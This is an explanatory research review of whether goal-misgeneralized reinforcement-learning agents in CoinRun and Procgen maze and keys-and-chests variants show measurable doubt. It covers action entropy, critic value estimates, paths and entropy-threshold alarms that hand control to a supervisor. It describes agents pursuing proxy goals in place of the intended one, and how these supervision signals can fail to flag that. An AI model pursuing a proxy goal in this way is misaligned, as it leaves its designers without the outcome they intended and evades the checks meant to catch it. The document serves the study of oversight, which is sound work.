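# Confidence and hesitation in goal-misgeneralized agents: CoinRun, maze and keys-and-chests

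## The agents, the three environments and what would count as hesitation

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies, saws and chasms, and tries to reach a coin at the right end. Researchers use it to study reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewarded results. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on this game until it reached the coin reliably, then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the hazards competently, but it mostly ran or jumped past the coin and continued to the wall at the right end.

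That agent does not look confused from the outside, but its neural network's outputs could still differ from those on ordinary levels. At every step, the network outputs a probability for each possible action and a forecast of future reward, and either could change when the coin is in an unusual place. A supervisor could use such a change as a signal to stop the agent or take over, without first working out which goal it had learned. If neither output changes, supervision has to rely on something else. "Confidence", "doubt" and "hesitation" refer here to measurable quantities like these and imply nothing about whether the agent has experiences.

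Most of the evidence comes from three small game environments that researchers modified to produce goal misgeneralization. There is a lot of evidence for CoinRun, some for a maze game and little for a game of keys and chests.

### Losing the goal and losing the skill

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained to pursue. The intended goal is the one the training reward was designed for, which in CoinRun is reaching the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that earned the same or similar reward during training, such as moving right. Pursuing the proxy goal leads to a different outcome only under a distribution shift, a difference between the levels an agent trained on and those it now meets.

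Loss of skill alone does not count as goal misgeneralization. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrated it with a CoinRun agent whose input images they had corrupted by changing the contrast. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the same distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization*, using an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner around the obstacles and accumulated penalties. Only the run with the misleading partner counts as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also require, as Langosco and colleagues do not, that the agent still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would make it perform well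 there.

Langosco and colleagues also gave the idea a formal version. Take a trajectory τ, the record of states and actions in one episode, and ask how probable it is under two rival accounts. On one account the behaviour comes from a goal-directed system with some unknown reward function R. On the other it comes from a "device", a fixed rule d for reacting to inputs. Averaging over all candidate rewards and all candidate rules, with prior weights η, gives

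p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories, p_agt(τ), the probability under the goal-directed account, exceeds p_dev(τ), the probability under the device account. Langosco and colleagues test this definition on scripted trajectories in a 20-by-20 grid. For trajectories that headed to the old goal position after the goal had moved, the negative log-probability was 14.1 on the goal-directed account and 30 on the device account, which made goal-directedness almost certain. For trajectories that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the figures were 72 and 69, and the probability of goal-directedness fell to about 0.07. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and they judge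 the CoinRun agent by watching it.

Neither definition involves confidence. The goal-directed account in the grid test allows any share of moves to be random, from none to all, so a trajectory with some wavering can still count as goal-directed. An agent could therefore misgeneralize with complete confidence or with a lot of wavering, and finding out which requires measurement.

### What changes between training and test

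All three environments are adapted from games in Procgen, a 16-game benchmark for testing how well agents generalize, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). A program generates the levels and varies their layout, backgrounds and objects, so agents cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes. This variety gives agents robust skills, but it does not help them learn the intended goal in CoinRun if the coin's position never varies.

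| Environment | Training levels | Test levels | Intended goal | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end, beside a wall | Coin in any accessible place | Reach the coin | Move right |
| Maze, variant 1 | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-right corner |
| Maze, variant 2 | Yellow diagonal line in a random place | Yellow gem and red diagonal line, each in a random place | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object |
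| Keys-and-chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Open chests | Collect keys |

In CoinRun, touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. The training version is close to the ordinary game, and the experimental change is made only at test time. Because training episodes ended at the coin, which lay against the end wall, the agent had almost no experience of continuing through a level after passing the coin. Shah and colleagues' page of videos, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows episodes where this happens. The agent reaches the end of the level, time eventually runs out, and it receives no reward.

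The first maze variant works the same way with a mouse and a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen of these agents, which differ in how much the cheese moved during training. For network n, it could be on any free tile in the top-right n-by-n squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later analyzed these networks. Most of the detailed work concerns the n = 5 network, for which the cheese moved a little during training but always stayed near the corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner therefore start out the same and usually split at a single place, called the decision square, which is the natural place to look for an agent wavering between the two goals.

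The second maze variant tests colour against shape rather than position. The agent is trained to reach a yellow line, then must choose between a yellow gem, which matches the old target's colour, and a red line, which matches its shape. Its training does not determine which is correct. Langosco and colleagues note that going for the gem is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines. Doubt in this environment would be a reasonable response to an ambiguous task, and not necessarily evidence that the agent had noticed an error.

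Keys-and-chests adapts a Procgen game called Heist, in which the player unlocks coloured locks to steal a gem. In the new version the agent walks through a maze picking up keys. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest brings a reward. While keys are scarce, gathering every key is a good strategy. Once keys outnumber chests two to one, half the keys are worthless, and detours to fetch them only delay the reward. Even in training, the proxy of collecting keys never matched the reward perfectly. The levels also have no clear equivalent of the maze's decision square, because an agent can visit a dozen objects in many orders, some sensible and some wasteful.

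A new level does not always show which goal an agent is pursuing. If the coin lies on the agent's path, an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it and collects the reward. A distinguishing level is one where pursuing the proxy goal leads to different behaviour from pursuing the intended goal. Only these levels allow a measurement of doubt to be compared with a known mistake.

### The agent and its training

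Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) throughout, a widely used actor-critic training method. The actor, or policy, gives each action a probability, and the critic produces a value estimate, which is a prediction of how much reward is still to come. The two share a convolutional network that extracts features from the image, but each also has layers of its own, so they can respond differently to the same image. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton and colleagues, 2020) describes a CoinRun agent of the same general type. That agent takes a single 64-by-64 image and outputs a value estimate and a set of action probabilities, and the program draws the next action at random according to those probabilities.

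In each round of training, many copies of the agent play for 256 steps each. The algorithm compares the rewards that followed each action with the critic's forecast, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than forecast and lowers the others. It also adjusts the critic's forecasts towards the actual returns. PPO's distinctive feature is that once an action's probability has moved about 20 per cent from its value at the start of the round, pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. Langosco and colleagues trained agents this way for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels at Procgen's hard setting.

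Two other training settings affect how the critic's output can be interpreted as a sign of doubt. The discount factor is 0.999, so a reward loses 0.1% of its value for each step the agent waits. A coin worth 10 counts for about 9.05 if it is 100 steps away and about 6.06 if it is 500 steps away. The critic's output should therefore depend much more on whether the agent will get the coin than on when. Training also rescaled the rewards, so the critic's raw output is not in units of coins, and its rises and falls are easier to interpret than its absolute level.

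An entropy bonus with weight 0.01 slightly rewards the actor for spreading probability across actions. The bonus is meant to keep the agent exploring, but it also stops training from making the agent fully certain in situations where a little randomness barely lowers its return.

The agent has no memory and no frame stacking (feeding in the last few images together), so it chooses each action from the current image alone. Unlike an earlier release, Procgen's version of CoinRun doesn't show the character's velocity on screen. Some spread in the action probabilities may therefore simply reflect that a still image doesn't show whether the character is rising or falling. The agent also can't detect that an expected reward has failed to arrive, because the network keeps no trace of having passed the coin once it leaves the picture. Any sign of trouble has to come from a single frame or from an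 outside observer who keeps a record of many frames.

### Entropy, and how it can mislead

The most obvious measure of doubt is action entropy, which expresses how spread out the actor's probabilities are in one state. Writing π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s,

H(s) = − Σ_a π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

Entropy is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when one action is certain. With Procgen's 15 actions, its maximum is ln 15, about 2.71 nats, when all actions are equally likely.

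Suppose an agent can run right, jump or turn back. If the probabilities are 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, the −p ln p terms are 0.058, 0.105 and 0.105, and the entropy is about 0.27 nats. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the terms are 0.347, 0.367 and 0.230, and the entropy is about 0.94 nats. If the entropy were 0.27 on training levels and 0.94 as the character approached a misplaced coin, there would be some reason to say the agent was hesitating.

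Suppose that three of the buttons make the character run right, and the agent uses each a third of the time. The entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, higher than in either example above, even though the agent always runs right and so shows no hesitation. This problem is likely in Procgen because every game offers the same 15 actions, whether or not it has a use for them. The package page, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, describes these actions as button combinations. Training also favours this spread, because dividing probability among buttons with the same effect increases the entropy bonus without reducing the reward.

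Cobbe and colleagues state only that some environments include actions that do nothing, and they give no count for any game. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) counted the redundant actions in eight games. Keshari took 400 states from random play, copied each one exactly, tried every action from the identical starting point, and compared the image, the reward and whether the episode ended over that step and the next four. CoinRun and the original Heist each had 9 distinct actions out of 15.

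The remedy is to add up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before computing the entropy. Raw entropy then splits exactly into two parts:

H(buttons) = H(effects) + average entropy among buttons with the same effect

Only the first part can reflect indecision about what to do. In Keshari's CoinRun agents, the raw entropy was 2.261 nats, equivalent to an even choice among nine or ten buttons. Merging the buttons that were equivalent in each state reduced it to 0.928 nats, comparable to an even choice between two or three behaviours, so about 59 per cent of the apparent indecision came from equivalent buttons. Using a single grouping for the whole game lowered the entropy only to 1.523 nats, because it misses buttons that coincide only in some states. For Heist, the entropy was 2.569 nats before merging and 1.689 after.

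These numbers do not carry over to the agents of Langosco and colleagues. Keshari, an independent researcher, trained CoinRun agents for 8 million steps on the easy setting, one twenty-fifth of the steps in the goal-misgeneralization experiments. They averaged 5.72 points out of 10 on unseen levels, compared with 3.28 for random button-pressing. A well-trained agent may be far more decisive. The count of distinct actions should carry over, along with the warning about raw entropy, because the count depends mainly on the game's controls.

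Maze was not among Keshari's eight games. Mini and colleagues list five actions for it, four moves and doing nothing, which implies that ten of the 15 buttons are duplicates and that the entropy after merging them cannot exceed ln 5, about 1.61 nats. There is no count of distinct actions for keys-and-chests, only for the game it came from.

Some harmless choices remain after merging. An agent on flat ground may be able to jump now or two steps later with the same eventual result, so its probabilities will be spread across both options. High entropy in one frame is therefore weak evidence of hesitation. It becomes informative when compared with the entropy in similar frames from training levels, with the same kind of terrain, the same distance from an enemy, and the coin in its usual place or out of it.

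### Value estimates and paths

The critic offers a different kind of sign. In symbols, the value estimate approximates

V(s_t) ≈ E[ r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + … ], with γ = 0.999

where r stands for reward and E for the average over what might happen next. A critic that had learned how reward depends on the coin would lower its forecast sharply once the actor had run past the coin and showed no tendency to turn round. A critic that had learned to associate reward with the end wall would raise its forecast all the way to the wall. The value estimate can thus fail as a warning signal while working exactly as training shaped it, and a high value on a test level is no evidence that the agent is on course. Unlike entropy, it also has no natural zero point for doubt. A low forecast may mean an unfamiliar situation or simply a dangerous one, with a saw in the way.

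An agent's path is the only signal that doesn't require access to the network. Stops, reversals, circling near the coin or abandoned detours would suggest competing tendencies. This measure works well in mazes, where every step off the shortest route is wasted. In CoinRun, however, a pause may be good play if an enemy is pacing back and forth ahead.

Paths also depend on how the program turns probabilities into actions, so two paths are comparable only if the same rule produced them. If the program draws at random, an agent that gives its preferred action a probability of 0.94 will still do something else on about 6% of steps, and the resulting jitter can look like hesitation. If it always takes the most probable action, the jitter disappears, but the path no longer shows when two actions were almost equally probable. The rule also affects performance. The scores of Keshari's CoinRun agents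 on unseen levels fell from 5.72 to 3.57, statistically no better than random play, when they had to take the most probable action.

### From a signal to an alarm

A novelty trigger is a safeguard that stops the learned behaviour, or calls for help, when one of these signals crosses a threshold. For example, it might hand control to an expert whenever the entropy H(s) exceeds some value h, as researchers have tried with CoinRun agents. The designer usually has to choose h using only familiar levels, because the trigger is meant to catch situations nobody foresaw.

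The trigger can make two kinds of error: it can activate when the agent would have done well without it (a false alarm), or fail to activate when the agent is pursuing the wrong goal (a miss). Lowering h reduces misses but increases false alarms. An episode contains many steps, and a false alarm can occur at each one. If h is set so high that only one training frame in a thousand exceeds it, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 200-step episode is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent, assuming the frames are independent. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but a threshold that looks very strict for a single frame can still interrupt many ordinary episodes.

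The timing of an alarm also matters. One that goes off when the CoinRun agent is pressed against the far wall has detected something, but by then the agent has left the coin far behind. In the maze, an alarm is most useful at or before the decision square. An alarm for novelty also detects goal problems only indirectly. It may go off at an odd-looking background that the agent handles without trouble, or fail to go off on a level where the only unusual thing is a coin a few pixels across in an otherwise ordinary scene.

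## Why a policy with the wrong goal could stay confident: the theory

Several theoretical arguments suggest that an agent's action probabilities and value estimate need not change when the coin is moved from its usual place. These arguments fit CoinRun best and keys-and-chests worst, and measurements could prove their predictions wrong.

### If the network discards the coin

The actor and critic that Langosco and colleagues trained both work from features, a list of numbers that the shared convolutional network computes from the image. Take a frame x with the coin in an unusual place, and a frame x′ that is identical except that it has no coin. Frames like x′ are ordinary, because in training the coin came into view only near the end of a level. Write φ(x) for the features of frame x. If φ(x) = φ(x′), then

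π(a | x) = π(a | x′) for every action a, and V(x) = V(x′)

The entropy is also the same, and so is any other score that a novelty trigger computes from the features, so no threshold can separate the two frames. Given the same random draws, the agent will also take the same course through the level unless it touches the coin.

Exact equality is a strong assumption, but a weaker version of the argument needs only similar features. Suppose the actor's last step is linear. It multiplies the features by a matrix W and adds a constant to get one score z per action, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that softmax at least halves any difference between two sets of scores. Measuring each difference by its largest entry,

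max |π − π′| ≤ ½ max |z − z′| ≤ ½ ‖W‖ max |φ − φ′|

where ‖W‖ is the largest row sum of absolute weights in W. A linear critic obeys a similar bound without the factor of ½. If the actor or critic has further layers of its own, each one contributes another constant to the bound.

For example, if the coin changes each action's score by at most 0.1, it changes each action's probability by at most 0.05. Nair also showed that softmax comes close to this limit when two actions share nearly all the probability equally. The probabilities change less when the actor is already confident. If an action has probability 0.94, changing each score by up to 0.1 lowers that probability to about 0.93 at worst. If two other actions share the remainder, the entropy rises from 0.27 to 0.31 nats, which ordinary variation between frames could easily hide.

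The bound guarantees that similar features give similar outputs, but different features can also give similar outputs, because W may cancel the difference. A detector that reads the features directly could therefore detect a coin that leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The argument does not apply to a detector that reads the raw image.

Image classifiers can lose information in this way. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers whose output layer becomes less certain as features move away from those of the training data. They trained them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether their uncertainty could pick out photographs of house numbers. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a random house-number photograph gets a higher uncertainty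 score than a random CIFAR-10 photograph. Guessing would give 0.5. One classifier scored 0.498, although it classified 93.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its network had mapped the house numbers onto features typical of the training data, a failure known as feature collapse.

The same method scored 0.959 with a network constrained to keep distinct inputs apart. The constraint accounts for only part of the difference between the two scores, because the networks also had different architectures. The constraint combined residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. The CoinRun network has residual connections, but Langosco and colleagues list no spectral normalization among their training settings.

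Feature collapse is not inevitable, however. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.94 on the same pair of image sets, using the entropy of an ordinary classifier. The collapse that van Amersfoort and colleagues analyzed also came partly from their method's training objective, which PPO does not use. But a misplaced coin leaves most of the frame unchanged, whereas a house number differs from a photograph of a dog in almost every pixel. The classifier results make the lost-information argument plausible for CoinRun but do not establish it. Experiments that let the agent ask for help provide some evidence on whether its network represents the coin.

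### Entropy over actions is not doubt about goals

Even if information about the coin or cheese reaches the actor, its action entropy may not show which goal the agent is pursuing. Suppose that at the maze's decision square, an agent must step left to reach the cheese or up to reach the corner. If it gives the two goals equal weight and chooses actions in proportion to those weights, each action has probability 0.5 and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A network that has settled on the corner always steps up, so its entropy is 0, even if the corner is the wrong goal.

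One square earlier, both goals require the same step. The undecided agent's entropy is 0 there too, so an entropy trigger can't detect its indecision until the routes diverge. Harmless choices, such as when to jump in CoinRun, can also raise entropy when the agent has no doubt about the goal.

A standard identity separates the two sources of spread. If the agent gives goal g the weight b(g), then

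H(action) = I(action; goal) + Σ_g b(g) H(action | g)

The mutual information I(action; goal) measures how much the choice of goal affects the action, and the last term is the average entropy that remains once the goal is fixed. Mukhoti and colleagues use the same identity with different models in place of different goals. If one goal gives left and up probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an equally weighted second goal reverses them, the total entropy is 0.69 nats. Of this, 0.37 comes from uncertainty about the goal and 0.33 from randomness within each goal, after rounding. With one goal and two equally good routes, the total is again 0.69, but none of it comes from uncertainty about the goal. A single actor's output gives only the total, so splitting it requires comparing several policies.

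The entropy of a single network also doesn't respond consistently to unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and then showed them pictures of clothing. Entropy was high for ambiguous digits, as it should be. But for the same picture of clothing, different networks trained on the same data could have low, high or intermediate entropy. If policies behave like these classifiers, two identically trained CoinRun agents might differ on an unfamiliar level, with one showing more entropy and the other less.

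### What training rewards

None of CoinRun's training levels is a distinguishing level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on non-distinguishing levels never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy optimally.

A learner that kept track of probabilities would remain undecided between the two goals. By Bayes' rule,

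P(coin | data) / P(wall | data) = [P(data | coin) / P(data | wall)] × [P(coin) / P(wall)]

Every reward in training is equally likely whether the goal is the coin or the wall, so the ratio in the first bracket is 1 and the odds don't change, even after 100,000 levels. PPO doesn't track these odds, and on these levels an agent that would turn aside for a misplaced coin earns no more than one that would ignore it. Allowing for both goals earns no extra reward. What the agent learns therefore depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to learn some patterns more readily than others.

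That bias may work against the coin once the agent has learned to use another cue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained maze agents to reach one coloured object and then, in a second stage, another. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's other feature much less than when the objects had nothing in common. By analogy, an agent that already collects every reward by running right has little to gain from learning about coins. The analogy is loose, since the CoinRun agents had only one stage of training.

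A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to change this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns from 0 to 1 and prove that if distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of training, some policy that pursues the proxy optimally comes within ε of the best possible training return. Suppose distinguishing levels make up one training level in a thousand and every level in deployment, and a policy that pursues the proxy on them can lose more than half the maximum return. Such a policy could then lose at most 0.001 in training but more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. It does not establish that PPO will find it or how confident it would be. Training methods that seek out distinguishing levels are one proposed remedy.

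### What a Bayes-optimal agent would do

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) models how an agent would behave if it did take account of its uncertainty about which environment it is in. The model is an epistemic POMDP, a partially observed Markov decision process in which the environment's identity is hidden. Each episode starts by drawing one environment at random from those consistent with the training data, weighted by their probability. The agent isn't told which one was drawn, so it has to do well on average across them. If the prior is right, a policy's average return in this process equals its expected return at test time, so the policy that does best there also generalizes best.

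Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the training levels as fully known, in which case some policy without memory or randomness is always optimal. When the environment is uncertain, the best policy generally uses memory, and the best policy without memory generally involves some randomness. Standard training therefore aims at a kind of policy that is often wrong for unfamiliar levels.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label, losing a point for each wrong guess and trying again until it is right or has used 20 turns. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action and picks the highest. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess for the rest of the episode. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first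 mistake and one that worked down the labels from most to least likely, matched it on the training pictures and beat it on new ones, so the training score did not show which agents could recover from a mistake. This repetition is especially pronounced with DQN, whereas a PPO agent keeps some randomness and may escape a mistake by chance.

Even for an optimal policy, the same uncertainty can produce different entropy depending on the task. In a version of the guessing game with unlimited turns and no discounting, an optimal memoryless agent guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. If two labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it guesses the first 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, so its entropy is 0.56 nats. With the same probabilities but only one guess, the optimal agent always chooses the likelier label, so its entropy is 0.

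A second construction resembles the maze. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left-or-right forks with a reward that is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right end. An agent that reaches a wrong end starts again from the top. The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the top fork, then keeps going in the same direction, so its entropy is ln 2 at the top and 0 below. If the agent instead turns against its chosen direction 10 per cent of the time at each of nine lower forks, its chance of success per attempt falls from 50 to about 19 per cent.

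Doubt about the goal should thus show up as a peak in entropy at the decision square, with low entropy before and after it. PPO's entropy bonus rewards entropy in every state, regardless of how uncertain the goal is, so it does not produce this pattern. Moderate entropy throughout an episode is therefore poor evidence of doubt.

In CoinRun, an agent that was unsure whether the coin or the wall was the goal might not hesitate, because it could touch the coin on its way to the wall. If this detour takes ten extra steps and adds no danger, a discount factor of 0.999 lowers the value of a reward at the wall by about 1 per cent. An agent that maximized its expected reward would make the detour if it gave the coin more than roughly a 1 per cent chance of being the goal. An agent that runs past a coin within easy reach is therefore not behaving as a well-informed but uncertain agent would, however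 steady its action probabilities are.

### No memory for surprise

Memory matters because the evidence that something is wrong often builds up over an episode. A Bayes-optimal agent with memory could go to the corner, find no reward and turn back for the cheese. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues cannot do this reliably because they have no memory. On its way back, the mouse passes through the same squares with the cheese in the same place, so the network receives the same images and outputs the same probabilities, which favour going to the corner.

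An outside observer can keep a record of past frames, which the agent lacks. Suppose an unusual level raises some score by 0.2 standard deviations per frame, with the same bell-shaped variation on familiar and unusual levels. A single frame then gives an AUC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing, while averaging 100 independent frames gives about 0.92. The real gain would be smaller because neighbouring frames are far from independent, and the agent keeps acting while the observer collects them. Averaging also cannot recover information that the network has discarded, because if each frame's features are the same with and without the coin, their average is the same too.

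Keys-and-chests is a partial exception because the picture shows the keys the agent has collected. This gives a memoryless network some information about the past, but not which chests the agent has opened or how long it has wandered.

### When both objects reach the output

The case for steady confidence is weaker when the network has to represent both of the objects that compete at test time. In the second maze variant, if the network uses both colour and shape, the agent should be drawn to some degree to both the yellow gem and the red line. If the two attractions were equally strong and pointed in different directions, two actions would have equal scores and the entropy would be ln 2. If the network uses colour alone, the red line has no effect on it, just as a misplaced coin has no effect on a network that discards coins, and the agent can go to the gem without conflict.

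Brown and Young tested a similar choice on a larger scale. They placed their maze agents in levels with two objects, covering 276 pairs of colours and shapes, and recorded which object each agent reached first in 100 episodes per pair. They then gave every object a score for each agent and modelled its choices as

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

For pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.73 per cent of the time. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together, even though training had not constrained these choices. Shape tended to influence the choices more than colour did.

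Consistent preferences don't show whether an agent is conflicted when it chooses. A score difference of 1 corresponds to choosing A in 73 per cent of episodes. The agent might choose at random in every maze, with a 73 per cent probability of A and an entropy of 0.58 nats at the fork. It could also choose with complete certainty in every maze, taking A in 73 per cent of layouts and B in the rest, perhaps according to which is closer. Only the action probabilities at the fork can distinguish these cases, because Brown and Young's counts of which object came first would be the same in both.

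Keys-and-chests differs from both mazes because the agent needs both objects to earn anything. A network that discarded information about either would perform badly in training, so the lost-information argument fails here. The Bayesian argument also changes, because the training rewards identify opening chests as the intended goal and a Bayes-optimal agent would have no doubt about it. Langosco and colleagues name only CoinRun and the maze as environments where training leaves the link between states and rewards underspecified. Hoarding keys looks more like a habit that helped the agent earn rewards while keys were scarce. An agent surrounded by keys may well have high entropy, but much of it could come from choosing which key to fetch next.

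### Predictions for each environment

The table shows what these arguments imply if the agent has learned the proxy goal. It compares each case with similar frames from training levels.

| Environment | Action entropy | Value estimate | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Unchanged near the coin; may change at the end wall | Unchanged by the coin; high near the wall | Past the coin without slowing |
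| Maze, variant 1 | Peak at the decision square if the cheese affects the actor; otherwise flat | Changes with the cheese's position only if the critic uses it | Direct to one target, with possible wavering at the decision square |
| Maze, variant 2 | Peak where the routes to gem and line part, if both colour and shape count | May fall, since neither object fully matches the training target | Direct if one feature dominates; otherwise some wavering |
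| Keys-and-chests | May rise with the number of keys in reach | May be too high, since each key in training signalled a chest to open | Detours and reversals, even without doubt about the goal |

The CoinRun prediction is the easiest to refute. If erasing a misplaced coin from a frame substantially changes the action probabilities, the network has not discarded the coin. The agent hardly ever stood at the end wall in training, so a rival hypothesis, that training reduces entropy only in states the agent visits, predicts that entropy will rise there. The classifier results of Mukhoti and colleagues suggest instead that entropy could rise in some trained agents and fall in others.

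For the first maze variant, the prediction depends on how much the cheese moved in training. If it was always in the corner, the network could ignore it, as in CoinRun. If it moved within a five-by-five region, the agent had to locate it to finish the route, so the network probably represents it at least near the corner. With a very large region, the agent should learn to pursue the cheese. Any peak in entropy at the decision square should therefore be largest for networks trained with intermediate regions, where both goals can influence the actor. An entropy alarm is also most likely to be useful there, because the peak would come before the agent commits to the wrong route.

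## What the agents do when the goal moves: evidence from their paths

If the CoinRun network discards the coin, the agent should run past a misplaced coin without slowing down. Published accounts broadly fit that prediction, but most record where an episode ended and give little detail on how the agent got there. The same is true of the maze. Accounts of keys-and-chests describe behaviour but give no counts.

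### Counting misses in CoinRun

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin and carried on to the end. They measured capability failures on training levels and goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins, so they don't report how often the agent died or got stuck on the random-coin levels, where doubt would matter most.

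Either count could include agents that hesitated. An agent that stopped beside the coin, turned back and then ran to the wall would count as misgeneralizing, just like one that never slowed. An agent that wavered until time ran out would count as stuck.

As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin by accident. The agent missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, even when every training level had the coin at the far end. This hints that the coin still weakly attracts the agent, and that the network does not completely discard information about the coin.

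An agent can be weakly drawn to a coin without hesitating. If a nearby coin raised the probability of jumping from 0.30 to 0.33, the agent would collect a few more coins without pausing, and the entropy of that choice would rise by only about 0.02 nats. The agent might also jump at an oddly placed coin because it mistakes the coin for an obstacle, rather than because it is attracted to it.

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment and found almost no sign that the coin attracted the agents. They averaged results over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. Average reward was nearly identical whether or not the coin was visible, and since only the coin gives a reward, the agents must have touched it about equally often in both conditions. Unlike the original agents, theirs had a memory (a recurrent layer of 256 units) and were trained with a different algorithm. Any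 attraction to the coin is therefore small, and it may depend on the network or the training method. The replication also suggests that a lack of memory is not the main reason agents run past the coin, because agents that could have kept a record of passing it ran past it too.

Small changes to training had a much larger effect than the coin's visibility. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, goal misgeneralization fell sharply, and more randomization reduced it further. A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies that, in the 2 per cent case, a policy could have kept ignoring misplaced coins during training and lost at most 2 per cent of the maximum return, but PPO mostly moved away from such policies.

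Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions where the coin could appear. They placed it at random in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, in steps of 10 per cent, which allows only three horizontal positions. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level. Agents trained with even fewer misplaced coins would be good ones to check for hesitation, since both goals might influence them, but neither team reports how such agents moved as they approached a coin.

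### Jumping at the wall

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard *CoinRun* agent on the same number of levels and steps. It collected the coin on 59 per cent of test levels, slightly more often than a script that only moved right. In one episode, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin still visible behind it. In another, it stayed at the left of the level, near some monsters, and never reached the coin.

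The agent's behavior in the first episode looks like persistence. In training, moving and jumping to the right had always finished the level, and the agent kept doing this after it stopped working. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, their agent went through it and kept going.

The second episode looks more like hesitation. Armstrong and colleagues describe the agent as too afraid to approach the monsters, and apologize for the anthropomorphism. But the delay may have nothing to do with the misplaced coin, since monsters also appear on ordinary levels, and Langosco and colleagues counted getting stuck among the capability failures on training levels. Testing for a connection would require rerunning the same level with the coin at the right-hand end. If the agent still stayed on the left, the coin's position would not be the cause.

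### The corner and the cheese

In the first maze variant, the agent trained with the cheese always in the corner goes to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues found that performance on fully random mazes improved as they enlarged the region where the cheese could appear during training, up to a size of 16. But the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because by then the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

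Agents trained with medium-sized regions might waver at every fork, or they might go straight to the cheese in some mazes and straight to the corner in others. Average performance would look the same in both cases, but the action probabilities at the decision square can distinguish them. Researchers have recorded these probabilities for some of these agents.

### The gem and the line

In the second maze variant, Langosco and colleagues report that the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. With that sample size, the true rate is plausibly between about 81 and 94 per cent. They also report that the agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but do not say how often.

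The 89 per cent figure may also overstate how often the agent faced a choice. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the image to the agent's 64-by-64 view erased line objects about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. If these losses were independent, the agent would see both objects only about 40 per cent of the time and neither about 10 per cent of the time. It has no choice to make when it sees only the gem. Some of the episodes in which it got stuck could be ones where it saw neither object and so had nothing to head for, although nobody has checked.

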